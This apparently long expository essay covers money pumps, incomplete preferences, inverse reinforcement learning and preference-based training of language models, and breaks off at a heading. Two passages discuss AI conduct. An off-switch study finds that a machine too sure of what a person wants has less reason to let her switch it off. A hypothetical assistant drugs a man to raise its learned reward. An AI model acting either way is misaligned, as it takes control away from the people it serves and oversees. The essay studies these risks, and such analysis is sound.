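1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. If you refuse, you may swap it for the associate post.
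3. If you refuse that too, you may swap it for the assistant post.

The academic would accept the last offer, so refusing the second would leave them with the assistant post. They prefer the associate post to the assistant post, so they would accept the second offer. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore make them an associate professor, and they would rather be a full professor with $20 less. They pay, though they could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

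To keep a resolution to refuse everything, the academic would have to turn down the assistant post at the end despite preferring it. Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference in this way. If the academic changes their preferences instead, they concede that the original ones were at fault.

His principle is that a set of preferences is irrational if there is any possible situation in which it forces someone to behave irrationally, such as by knowingly paying for what they could keep for free. He does not claim that people with cyclic preferences are likely to meet such a dean. One could reject the principle and think that harmless cyclic preferences need not be changed.

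A similar money pump works against a simplified version of the Allais choices. A woman prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a second round, where a coin toss decides whether she wins $3 million, so her overall chance of winning is one in three. A dealer tells her that if she reaches the second round, he will offer her a certain $1 million in place of the toss. She knows she would accept, which turns her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that less than the original ticket, so she pays the dealer a small fee now not to make the offer, although she could have kept the ticket for free and refused the offer later.

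Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend the method to Ellsberg's bets. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A man would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown urn, and likewise for black. Someone offers to tell him whether the balls drawn from the two urns are the same colour. If they are, the two bets on red win or lose together, so he has no reason to prefer the known urn. If they aren't, a bet on red from the unknown urn wins exactly when a bet on black from the known urn does, and he may well be indifferent again. If so, whatever he hears, he would swap his bet on the known urn for one on the unknown urn to save a small charge. He doesn't want to make that swap beforehand, so he pays to avoid the news. Elga and Gustafsson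 prove that some reversal like this occurs even if he isn't indifferent after hearing that the colours differ. They assume that his preferences are complete and transitive, and they acknowledge many unanswered objections to the inference that someone who can be exploited is irrational.

### Values that resist comparison

Robert Aumann called the completeness axiom "perhaps the most questionable" (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026) and worked out an early utility theory without it. The main reason to doubt the axiom is that some values seem incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for weighing them.

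The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If she found the egg and the album equally good, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, since she prefers it to the egg alone. So she is not indifferent between the egg and the album, and her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

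The argument assumes that if A ~ B and A+ ≻ A, then A+ ≻ B. This can fail when differences are too small to notice. Someone might be indifferent between coffee with one lump of sugar and with two, and between two lumps and three, because they can't taste the difference, and still prefer three lumps to one. But the owner of the egg can tell that she has an extra dollar, so her case doesn't depend on imperceptible differences. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens work out the exact conditions under which arguments of this form reveal incompleteness. They conclude that even when those conditions hold, the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice.

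Sometimes one option is better by her standards and she just can't tell which, so her preferences only seem incomplete and more reflection would help. That is less plausible when she knows the egg's price, remembers everything in the album and still finds that a dollar makes no difference. For Gustafsson, preferences are dispositions to rank things when one compares them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum in advance. On that definition, her preferences are incomplete only if she compares the options and still can't rank them, not if she just hasn't thought about them yet.

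Gaps in a person's preferences are easy to mistake for inconsistency. Suppose someone cannot rank an egg against an album. If forced to choose, she may take the egg over the album today, and tomorrow take the album over the egg plus a dollar. She also takes the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, so an observer will record a cycle. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

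### Does a gap have to cost anything?

A money pump can also work on someone with incomplete preferences. The woman starts with the egg and the dollar. She swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer either option, and then swaps the album for the egg alone for the same reason. She has lost a dollar. Unlike the academic, though, she could have refused either trade without going against any of her preferences.

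Thornley built on this in 2023 to attack a common claim in AI safety. The claim is that "coherence theorems" prove that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves them worse off in some respect and better off in none. Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about losses. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

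He also proposed a rule for people with gaps: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. The woman has given up A+, so she keeps the album when someone offers her the plain egg. Thornley argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming, the rule will never make her act against a preference. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. This would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and she would have kept X because she would have foreseen that both later options were worse.

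Yudkowsky replied that completeness was easy to add. If someone had no preference between two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump, and they would have no grounds to object, though Thornley's rule does give them grounds. Yudkowsky also compared the supposed counterexample to a rock, which no one can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, has gaps in its preferences and misses no free gains. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, so it doesn't violate completeness. He described an agent, as powerful as you like, that prefers A+ to A and has a gap between each of them and B. Another commenter noted that such an agent need not pass up free money, since someone with no preference between an apple and a banana can still accept a banana and $10,000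 for the apple.

John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a more practical objection. In their example, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either. If they have mushroom and refuse every trade that isn't a clear improvement, they will refuse anchovy and never get the chance to exchange it for pepperoni. Thornley replied that a person who looks ahead will accept anchovy so that they can exchange it for pepperoni. Wentworth objected that in real life people don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain later offer as a lottery and compare the lotteries. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's position with theorems, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the result to mean that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

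The rule has a drawback, which Wentworth also raised. Each option a person turns down limits what they may choose later, so over time they behave more and more like someone with complete preferences. Thornley accepts this, but thinks it could take a very long time.

Gustafsson has a pump that does not depend on the person happening to make the wrong trades. Suppose that the woman starts with the plain egg, A, and write A− for the egg less a dollar, A−− for the egg less two dollars, and B− for the album less a dollar. She hasn't got a preference between any version of the egg and any version of the album. She faces up to four choices:

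1. Take A−, or go on.
2. Take A−−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Take B−, or keep A.

At the last step she might choose either. If she continues at step 3, she could therefore end up with B−, which is worse than B, and she could not get anything she prefers to B. Gustafsson argues that she should play safe and take B. At step 2 she then faces a choice between A−− and B, and might take either. If she continues at step 1, she could therefore end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, and she could not get anything she prefers to A−. So she plays safe again and takes A−, paying a dollar when she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

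Thornley's rule blocks this. If she turns down B at step 3, the rule forbids her from taking B− at step 4, so she can go on to the end and keep the egg (A). Gustafsson considers a similar policy, under which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He objects that B is no longer available at step 4, so having turned it down shouldn't affect her choice. Since she doesn't prefer A to B−, he argues, it isn't irrational for her to take B−.

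The dispute is over whether options that are no longer available can affect what it is rational to choose now. If they can't, reason doesn't require her to follow the rule, but she can follow it anyway. If she reliably does, and knows that she does, she loses nothing and never acts against a preference, so Gustafsson's argument gives her little reason to fill the gaps in her preferences. The academic with cyclic preferences has no such policy, because refusing the last offer means turning down something they prefer.

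Completeness also matters to the case for the other axioms. Gustafsson assumes it in his arguments for full transitivity, for the stronger form of independence that expected utility theory needs, and for continuity, though not in his arguments against cycles and against the simplified Allais choices.

### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function cannot represent a gap in a person's preferences. If u(A) = u(B), any improvement to A breaks the tie, and if the two numbers differ, the person prefers one option to the other. A set of utility functions can represent a gap, because the person prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) cites papers by Aumann, who explored expected utility without completeness in 1962, and by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and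 Efe Ok, who developed the idea in 2004.

Suppose a woman can join an orchestra or work in a hospital. One function measures how well a job satisfies her love of music, the other measures how well it satisfies her wish to help people, and both also count pay. The orchestra scores (10, 0) and the hospital (0, 10), so she prefers neither job to the other. A pay rise that adds 1 to both of the orchestra's scores gives (11, 1), which she prefers to the original orchestra job but still not to the hospital. A rise that adds 10 gives (20, 10), and now she prefers the orchestra. The set of functions therefore represents both her lack of a preference and how large an improvement it would take to give her one. But it doesn't predict which job she will take while she has no preference.

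Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that even rational preferences can be incomplete, leaving some options unranked against each other. Whether this rules out a single utility function depends on what utility is. If a utility function only records a ranking, someone with incomplete preferences has no unique one. If it measures real strengths of desire, a single function could still exist, but the representation theorem couldn't establish that it does.

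Sets of functions also, oddly, allow someone to prefer a gamble to a certain option without preferring any of the gamble's possible outcomes to that option. Suppose the woman can either toss a coin between the orchestra and the hospital, or take a compromise job giving music lessons to patients. The coin toss has average scores of (5, 5) and the compromise scores (4, 4), so she prefers the coin toss because it scores higher on both functions. But she doesn't prefer either the orchestra, at (10, 0), or the hospital, at (0, 10), to the compromise, because each scores higher on one function and lower on the other.

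*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with negative dominance. Negative dominance is the principle that a person may prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proposes giving up independence. That would also mean giving up the model in which a person has a set of utility functions and compares gambles by their averages on each, because anyone who compares gambles this way obeys independence.

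## Can a person's values be learned from their behaviour?

To make a machine act on a person's values, someone has to give it those values in a form it can use. This is easy in chess, where a programmer scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and a program learns by trial and error to raise its score. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning and the score a reward. It is much harder to write down a score for cleaning a table well, let alone for making someone's life go well.

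Value learning means inferring what people value so that a machine can act on it. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. An algorithm observes someone's behaviour, makes an assumption about how well they plan, and looks for rewards that would lead a person with that planning ability to behave the same way. The result is a reward function, a kind of utility function that gives a number to each act in each situation.

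People sometimes pick the worse option, so an algorithm that assumed perfect planning would fail at the first slip. The usual remedy is to assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of an act is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a)).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

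Take a man whose canteen offers cake or fruit every day. If cake is worth 2 to him, fruit is worth 1 and β = 1, the probability that he takes cake is

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73.

With β = 3, the probability that he chooses cake rises to about 0.95. The algorithm does this calculation in reverse. If he takes cake on 20 days out of 25, the odds are 4 to 1, so β × (U(cake) − U(fruit)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. His choices determine only this product, so he may like cake much more than fruit and choose carelessly, or like it slightly more and choose carefully.

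Suppose he is trying to lose weight and would rather eat fruit, but gives in to cake most days. Noisy rationality allows for slips but treats them as random, so it predicts that he will choose the better option more often than not. With β still at 1, compare two hypotheses, that cake is better for him by 1 and that fruit is better for him by 1. Each choice of cake multiplies the odds in favour of the cake hypothesis by e, and each choice of fruit divides them by e. If the odds start even, after 20 cakes and 5 pieces of fruit they favour the cake hypothesis by e¹⁵, or more than three million to one. The more often he gives in, the more probability the algorithm assigns to cake being better for him, even though he would rather eat fruit.

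Several reward functions can fit a person's behaviour even when the assumption about planning is right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if we set the reward for each act to the logarithm of the probability that the person does it, the result fits any behaviour perfectly. But those rewards may not predict what the person will do when circumstances change. A woman who takes the stairs every morning may enjoy the exercise, or she may be in a hurry and find the lift slow, and we can't tell which until the lift gets faster. Watching people in different circumstances helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, but it applies only if we already know how the person turns rewards into actions.

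### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn without that knowledge. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns every act in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and weakness of will. A policy π is a complete list of what the person does in each situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows all of π, so the problem doesn't come from a lack of data.

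Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that this planner is hard to exclude, even though it is an absurd description of a person. Suppose the man in the canteen eats cake when alone and refuses it when his doctor is with him. Most people would guess that he likes cake, cares more about his health, and is weak-willed when nobody is watching. The table lists three other readings, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

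| Reading | Rewards when alone | Rewards with the doctor there | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He always succeeds | Eating 1, refusing 0 | Eating 0, refusing 1 | Picks the act with the highest reward |
| He always fails | Eating −1, refusing 0 | Eating 0, refusing −1 | Picks the act with the lowest reward |
| He wants nothing | Both 0 | Both 0 | Produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are |

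The reading on which he always succeeds uses the 1-and-0 function that fits any behaviour. All three readings and the guess about weak will predict his behaviour perfectly, but they differ on what an assistant should do for him. If he always succeeds, the assistant should bring him cake when he is alone. If he always fails, it should take the cake away when he is alone and urge him to eat it when the doctor is with him. If he wants nothing, it makes no difference what the assistant does.

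### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy is a million bits long. We can recover the policy from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate reading consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as an instruction to pick the act with the highest reward. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length, and a preference for simplicity won't rule them out.

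The same method also produces a reading with the opposite values to the sensible one. Let −R be the reward function R with every sign reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its reverse. The two reversals cancel, so −p applied to −R gives exactly the behaviour that p gives with R, and the program for this reading is hardly any longer than the program for the sensible one. On this reading, the man dislikes cake, dislikes being healthy even more, and is bad at avoiding what he dislikes.

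Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate readings. Some remain even if we also count the time a program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complicated excludes the three in the table, but it still allows mixtures, such as the reading that a man always succeeds on weekdays and wants nothing at weekends.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible reading is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible reading would also have to settle questions people disagree about. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in Allais's gambles were rational,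 and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the case. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to generate it. The laws of motion, for example, cover experiments nobody has run, but they are far shorter than a list of every planet's positions. If the man's behaviour comes from desires and a way of planning, the shortest program for it may well describe them. Physics has degenerate theories too, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that physicists can't discover laws.

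But the objection does not rule out the evil twin, because the twin and the sensible reading differ in length by only a few bits, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. The objection also holds only if the shortest program for a person divides cleanly into desires and planning. The experiments on planning, habit and Pavlovian reactions give little reason to expect that.

### The cost of guessing wrong

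An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function can do a great deal of harm. We can measure the harm by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy, judged by the person's true rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. Whatever policy h the assistant follows,

max Reg(h, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(h′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies h′. In other words, for any policy there is a reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

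Suppose the assistant must either serve the cake or take it away, and each outcome is worth between −1 and 1 to the man. The largest possible regret is 2, which happens if it serves the cake when that is worth −1 and taking it away is worth 1. If the assistant knows nothing about his rewards, tossing a coin gives it the lowest worst-case regret. At worst, one option is worth 1 and the other −1, so the coin toss averages 0 and the regret is 1. An assistant that made the ordinary guess about weak will might do very well outside the worst case, but it would have to get that guess from somewhere other than his behaviour.

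Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning requires normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible planning. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share such assumptions. Even a modest assumption, such as that people rarely set out to ruin their health, would let us reject the evil twin.

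If we ask the man what he wants, his answer is, in this model, one more act to explain, and we can rely on it only if we assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. Answers to surveys also change with the order of the questions. Armstrong has since tried to supply some of the missing assumptions by proposing a way to combine a person's partial preferences into one reward function.

It may also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a full house in a poker game against Bob, and she loses only if he has the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that he is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see whether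 she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's face, we would know which she wanted. For a human Alice, though, we would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's face.

Even an assistant that has learned the right rewards may not leave the man in charge of his own life. Suppose it has correctly worked out that he cares most about his health. By that standard, his own choices score 6 out of 10, and a drug that destroyed his appetite for cake would raise the score to 10. An assistant that only maximises the learned reward will give him the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture self-determination.

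### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

In practice, a rough model of how people plan would be enough if it gave roughly the right values. But Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a very slight error in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Later that year, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they worked out exactly how far someone's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred rewards go wrong.

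*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for people who are slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, or who choose more or less randomly than the algorithm assumes. The rewards learned from them work in new settings about as well as their own behaviour does. But this holds only if some reward function close to the true one explains everything a person does. It doesn't cover the dieter, because the reward function that best explains his lunches ranks cake above fruit, and he wants the reverse.

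Most methods also assume that people keep choosing in the same way throughout the period when their behaviour is observed. Someone who has just moved to a new country may order a dish to find out whether they like it, and an algorithm that ignores this will infer that they already do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this problem by inferring preferences from someone who is still learning.

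### What the training of language models assumes

Companies that train large language models mostly ask people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. An algorithm fits a reward model to their choices, so that each answer gets a score r, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula for the choice is

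P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, report that most providers depend heavily on this method and that there is little transparency about the process. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model but still trains on comparisons.

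Developers also write principles down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a list of principles. Under one of them, it chooses the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-western audience. Principles like this are reasons for ranking one answer above another, but the training signal is still the ranking.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility. The last two figures are probably raised by the sample, which was drawn from papers citing four well-known works closely tied to training on human preferences. The reviewers agreed only about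 half the time on whether a paper placed values in their social context (a "thick" account) or not (a "thin" one). They agreed about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined or described values, which doesn't depend on that distinction.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose a woman can't rank a candid reply to a grieving widower against a gentle one, so she picks each half the time, whether or not the candid reply contains a spelling mistake. Between the two candid versions, she picks the corrected one 95 per cent of the time. Under the formula, the gentle reply must have the same score as both candid versions, but the corrected version must score ln 19 ≈ 2.9 more than the misspelt one. No scores can meet both conditions, so the algorithm fits compromise scores and treats the mismatch as noise in her choices.

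*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a machine that can act at once, do nothing, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. Earlier work found that the machine has less reason to defer to the human if it is too certain of what she wants and treats her as irrational. Forced comparisons can lead it to mistake gaps in her preferences for irrationality. The paper proposes letting people select both answers and learning several utility functions at once. In a simulation, its algorithm recovered the rankings given by two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices. The simulated chooser had two fixed utility functions, but real people may not.

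Comparisons also don't record why someone prefers an answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written responses about how AI should behave, from people in 75 countries. About 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, and no other value was mentioned by more than a quarter. These percentages are approximate because coders agreed only moderately about how to classify the responses. Some of the people who asked for truthfulness meant that a model should give its sources, others that it should rely on experts, and a few that it should express unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A single score for each answer would have hidden these differences.

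*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong foundation for AI alignment. People often work out what they prefer from their reasons and values when a choice comes up, and their preferences change over time and across settings, so an assistant that tries to satisfy its user's preferences has no fixed target. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their roles and that the people affected would agree on. An AI tutor, for instance, would be judged by the standards of good tutoring, even when a pupil would prefer to be given the answers.

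In *Full-Stack Alignment*, a more detailed proposal, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts their career before their family behaves the same way whether they are driven by ambition or by fear of what others will think. A feed that maximises engagement treats compulsive scrolling as evidence of what the user wants.

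Edelman and colleagues also object to values written as plain text. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. The researchers want "thick" models of value, which include what a value is for and how it relates to other values. In one method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when wording a reply, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than which advice they prefer.

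A thick model is a set of openly stated normative assumptions, which is an advantage if value learning requires them. Edelman and colleagues say they restrict only the form that values take and leave the content to each person. But one version excludes "acquiring wealth" as merely a means to something else, which a person who loves building a fortune for its own sake might dispute. Edelman and colleagues also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

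### Preferences as a working substitute

Despite the critics' cases, preferences work well for many tasks. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer how travellers weigh distance, traffic, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists have used a similar method to study car owners in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. They estimated people's preferences from their behaviour under those taxes, then predicted how people would respond to different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The tax on new cars had hardly varied, so the economists could not have made that prediction from past behaviour without some estimate of preferences.

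*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts learning from rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another, such as choosing a route. Drivers are used to giving up some scenery for a faster journey, and few keep taking a road they wish they could avoid. Language models handle a much wider range of requests, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that training on comparisons has produced answers people like better and reduced harmful ones. Comparisons also let people express judgements they couldn't put into words, an advantage over written principles. The method is least reliable for people like a dieter whose most frequent choice is the one he most wants to stop making.

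## Do preferences about preferences need their own place in the model?

The dieter in the canteen prefers cake to fruit at lunchtime but wishes he didn't. An algorithm that infers his preferences from his lunch choices learns that he prefers cake, but not that he wishes he didn't. We could model the wish as a separate kind of preference or as one more thing he wants. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1970s.

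### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will. He called a desire to have or be rid of another desire a second-order desire, which is much like a meta-preference. If the person also wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, he called this a second-order volition.

Frankfurt illustrated the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would understand them better if he felt their craving. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, so he doesn't want to act on the craving. The philosopher Greenspan points out that a smoker who wants not to be moved by her desire to smoke may or may not want to lose the desire, though readers of Frankfurt often treat these two wishes as the same. An ex-smoker might like having an occasional craving, as long as she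 never smokes.

Frankfurt compared several addicts who all keep taking a drug. One hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase of Frankfurt's quoted on a Pomona College course page. Another addict may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* defines as someone who "does not care about his will". A third addict is glad to be addicted and would try to bring the craving back if it faded.

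The unwilling addict, the glad addict and the wanton could have identical records of drug-taking. But if they were offered a free and painless cure, the unwilling addict would accept it and the glad one would refuse. The wanton's response would be harder to interpret. He might accept the cure to save money, or refuse it because he happens to be craving the drug, but in neither case would he be choosing which desires to have.

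Frankfurt (2005) later traced these attitudes to people's ability to observe their own minds as if from a distance. Someone who notices a feeling can approve or disapprove of it, and can want to remain the sort of person who feels it or to be different.

### A smoker who would rather not prefer smoking

In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey restated the idea in terms of preferences. His smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would prefer to prefer abstaining. If S stands for "I smoke" and ∼S for "I don't smoke", both of these are true of her:

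S pref ∼S

(∼S pref S) pref (S pref ∼S)

The longer line contains ∼S pref S, the opposite of the shorter one. But it mentions that preference without asserting that she has it, much as "if it rains, we'll stay in" doesn't assert that it is raining. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that Jeffrey's "pref" belongs to the same grammatical category as the logician C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication. "Pref" joins whole sentences, including sentences about preferences. The smoker would contradict herself only if she preferred smoking to abstaining and abstaining to smoking at the same time.

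It is easy to find numbers that fit her:

| | She prefers smoking | She prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 4 | 0 |
| She abstains | 2 | 9 |

She currently prefers smoking, which is worth 4 to her, over abstaining, which is worth only 2 because it would mean an afternoon of craving. If she preferred abstaining, she would abstain without a struggle, which would be worth 9. So she would like to have that preference, even though she acts on the one she has.

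The example works because abstaining is worth more to her without the craving. Suppose instead that she cared only about whether she smokes, with smoking worth 4 and abstaining worth 2 whatever she preferred. A preference for abstaining would lead her to do what she values less, so she would have good reason to keep the preference she has. But rational people can be discontented with their own preferences, even when those preferences lead them to do what they prefer, if they care what it is like to want something or what sort of person it makes them.

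Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that people can rank whole rankings of options. A man might rank beef above fish and fish above lentils, but think he ought to rank them the other way round. He might count it as progress to put fish first, lentils next and beef last. A single ideal ranking can't record this, because it doesn't determine which of the other rankings is better. Sen thought morality needed such comparisons, since few people have the most moral ranking and some fall further short than others.

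Sen also applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners will each serve two years if both keep silent and ten if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves twenty. A prisoner who cares only about his own sentence does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve ten years. If both had preferred to keep silent as long as the other did, and had trusted each other, they would have served two. Each prisoner therefore has a selfish reason to wish that both were less selfish, though he would do better still if only the other changed. This is close to what the first LessWrong commenter meant by calling it a winning strategy to act as if other people's values mattered.

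The economist Albert Hirschman asked in 1984 how anyone could observe meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences. If a woman always has the preferences she wants to have, her meta-preferences explain nothing that her preferences don't already explain. If she never has them and her behaviour never changes, an observer may doubt that the meta-preferences exist. Hirschman thought that changes in behaviour were the evidence, as when a smoker complains of her habit for years, struggles with it and finally quits. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also quit when cigarettes get more expensive or a doctor frightens them.

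### Are these just more preferences?

Gary Watson replied to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires. An addict may want the drug, want to refrain, and want the desire to refrain to win. The third desire just joins the competition between the first two. Watson saw no reason to treat that third desire as the addict's own point of view, since the craving is his as well.

In 1992, Alfred Mele questioned whether self-control requires preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences. As Ji (2025) recounts his argument in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, a person might resist a piece of cake without any wish about their desires. They may have reached a compromise between two first-order desires, such as wanting the cake and wanting to be thinner. Mele's example shows that self-control doesn't require meta-preferences, but it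 leaves open whether some people have them and act on them.

In 2011, Donald Bruckner accepted that people have second-order preferences but thought they belong among a person's other preferences. On his view, they are relevant only to actions that would change or maintain first-order preferences. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes therefore has a reason to see a hypnotist, but that wish gives her no reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her unless refusing would weaken the habit.

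To test this, suppose she has booked a hypnotist who is certain to remove the craving tonight, so one more cigarette this afternoon can't affect whether she loses it. On Bruckner's view, her only reasons not to smoke it are ordinary ones like her health. That seems right if all she wants is to be rid of the craving, but wrong if she has one of Frankfurt's volitions and doesn't want the craving to move her to smoke even once.

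Such a volition can still go into a utility function if the outcomes include what moved her to act. The smoker's table is already a single utility function, because it gives a number to each of four possible worlds, and each world includes her state of mind as well as what she does. A defender of hidden utility functions can therefore accept everything Jeffrey said about her and deny that she needs a second function. A utility function can even cover the LessWrong commenter's example of someone who would turn down utopia to keep their present values, by giving high numbers to worlds in which those values survive.

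This requires a larger set of outcomes than most models use. If the only outcomes are smoking and abstaining, the function can record the 4 and the 2 but not the 9. The algorithm that observed the dieter had the same limitation, because it assigned rewards only to what he ate. An assistant that had learned only the left-hand column of the smoker's table would offer her a lighter, but with the whole table it would offer her the hypnotist.

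To fill in the right-hand column, we would have to ask her or see whether she accepts a cure. We can't fill it in by watching her smoke, because she is never in the situations it describes. As with the dinner guest's apple, the finer description explains her choice only if we have evidence for that description besides the choice itself.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2012 that economists should use "preference" to mean a total comparison, which takes in everything the person considers relevant. By this definition, when the smoker prefers to smoke, she has already counted her dislike of being a smoker. The definition is convenient for predicting what she will do next, but she still has a meta-preference, because she can still wish that her total comparison came out differently.

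### Guilt, pride and the menu

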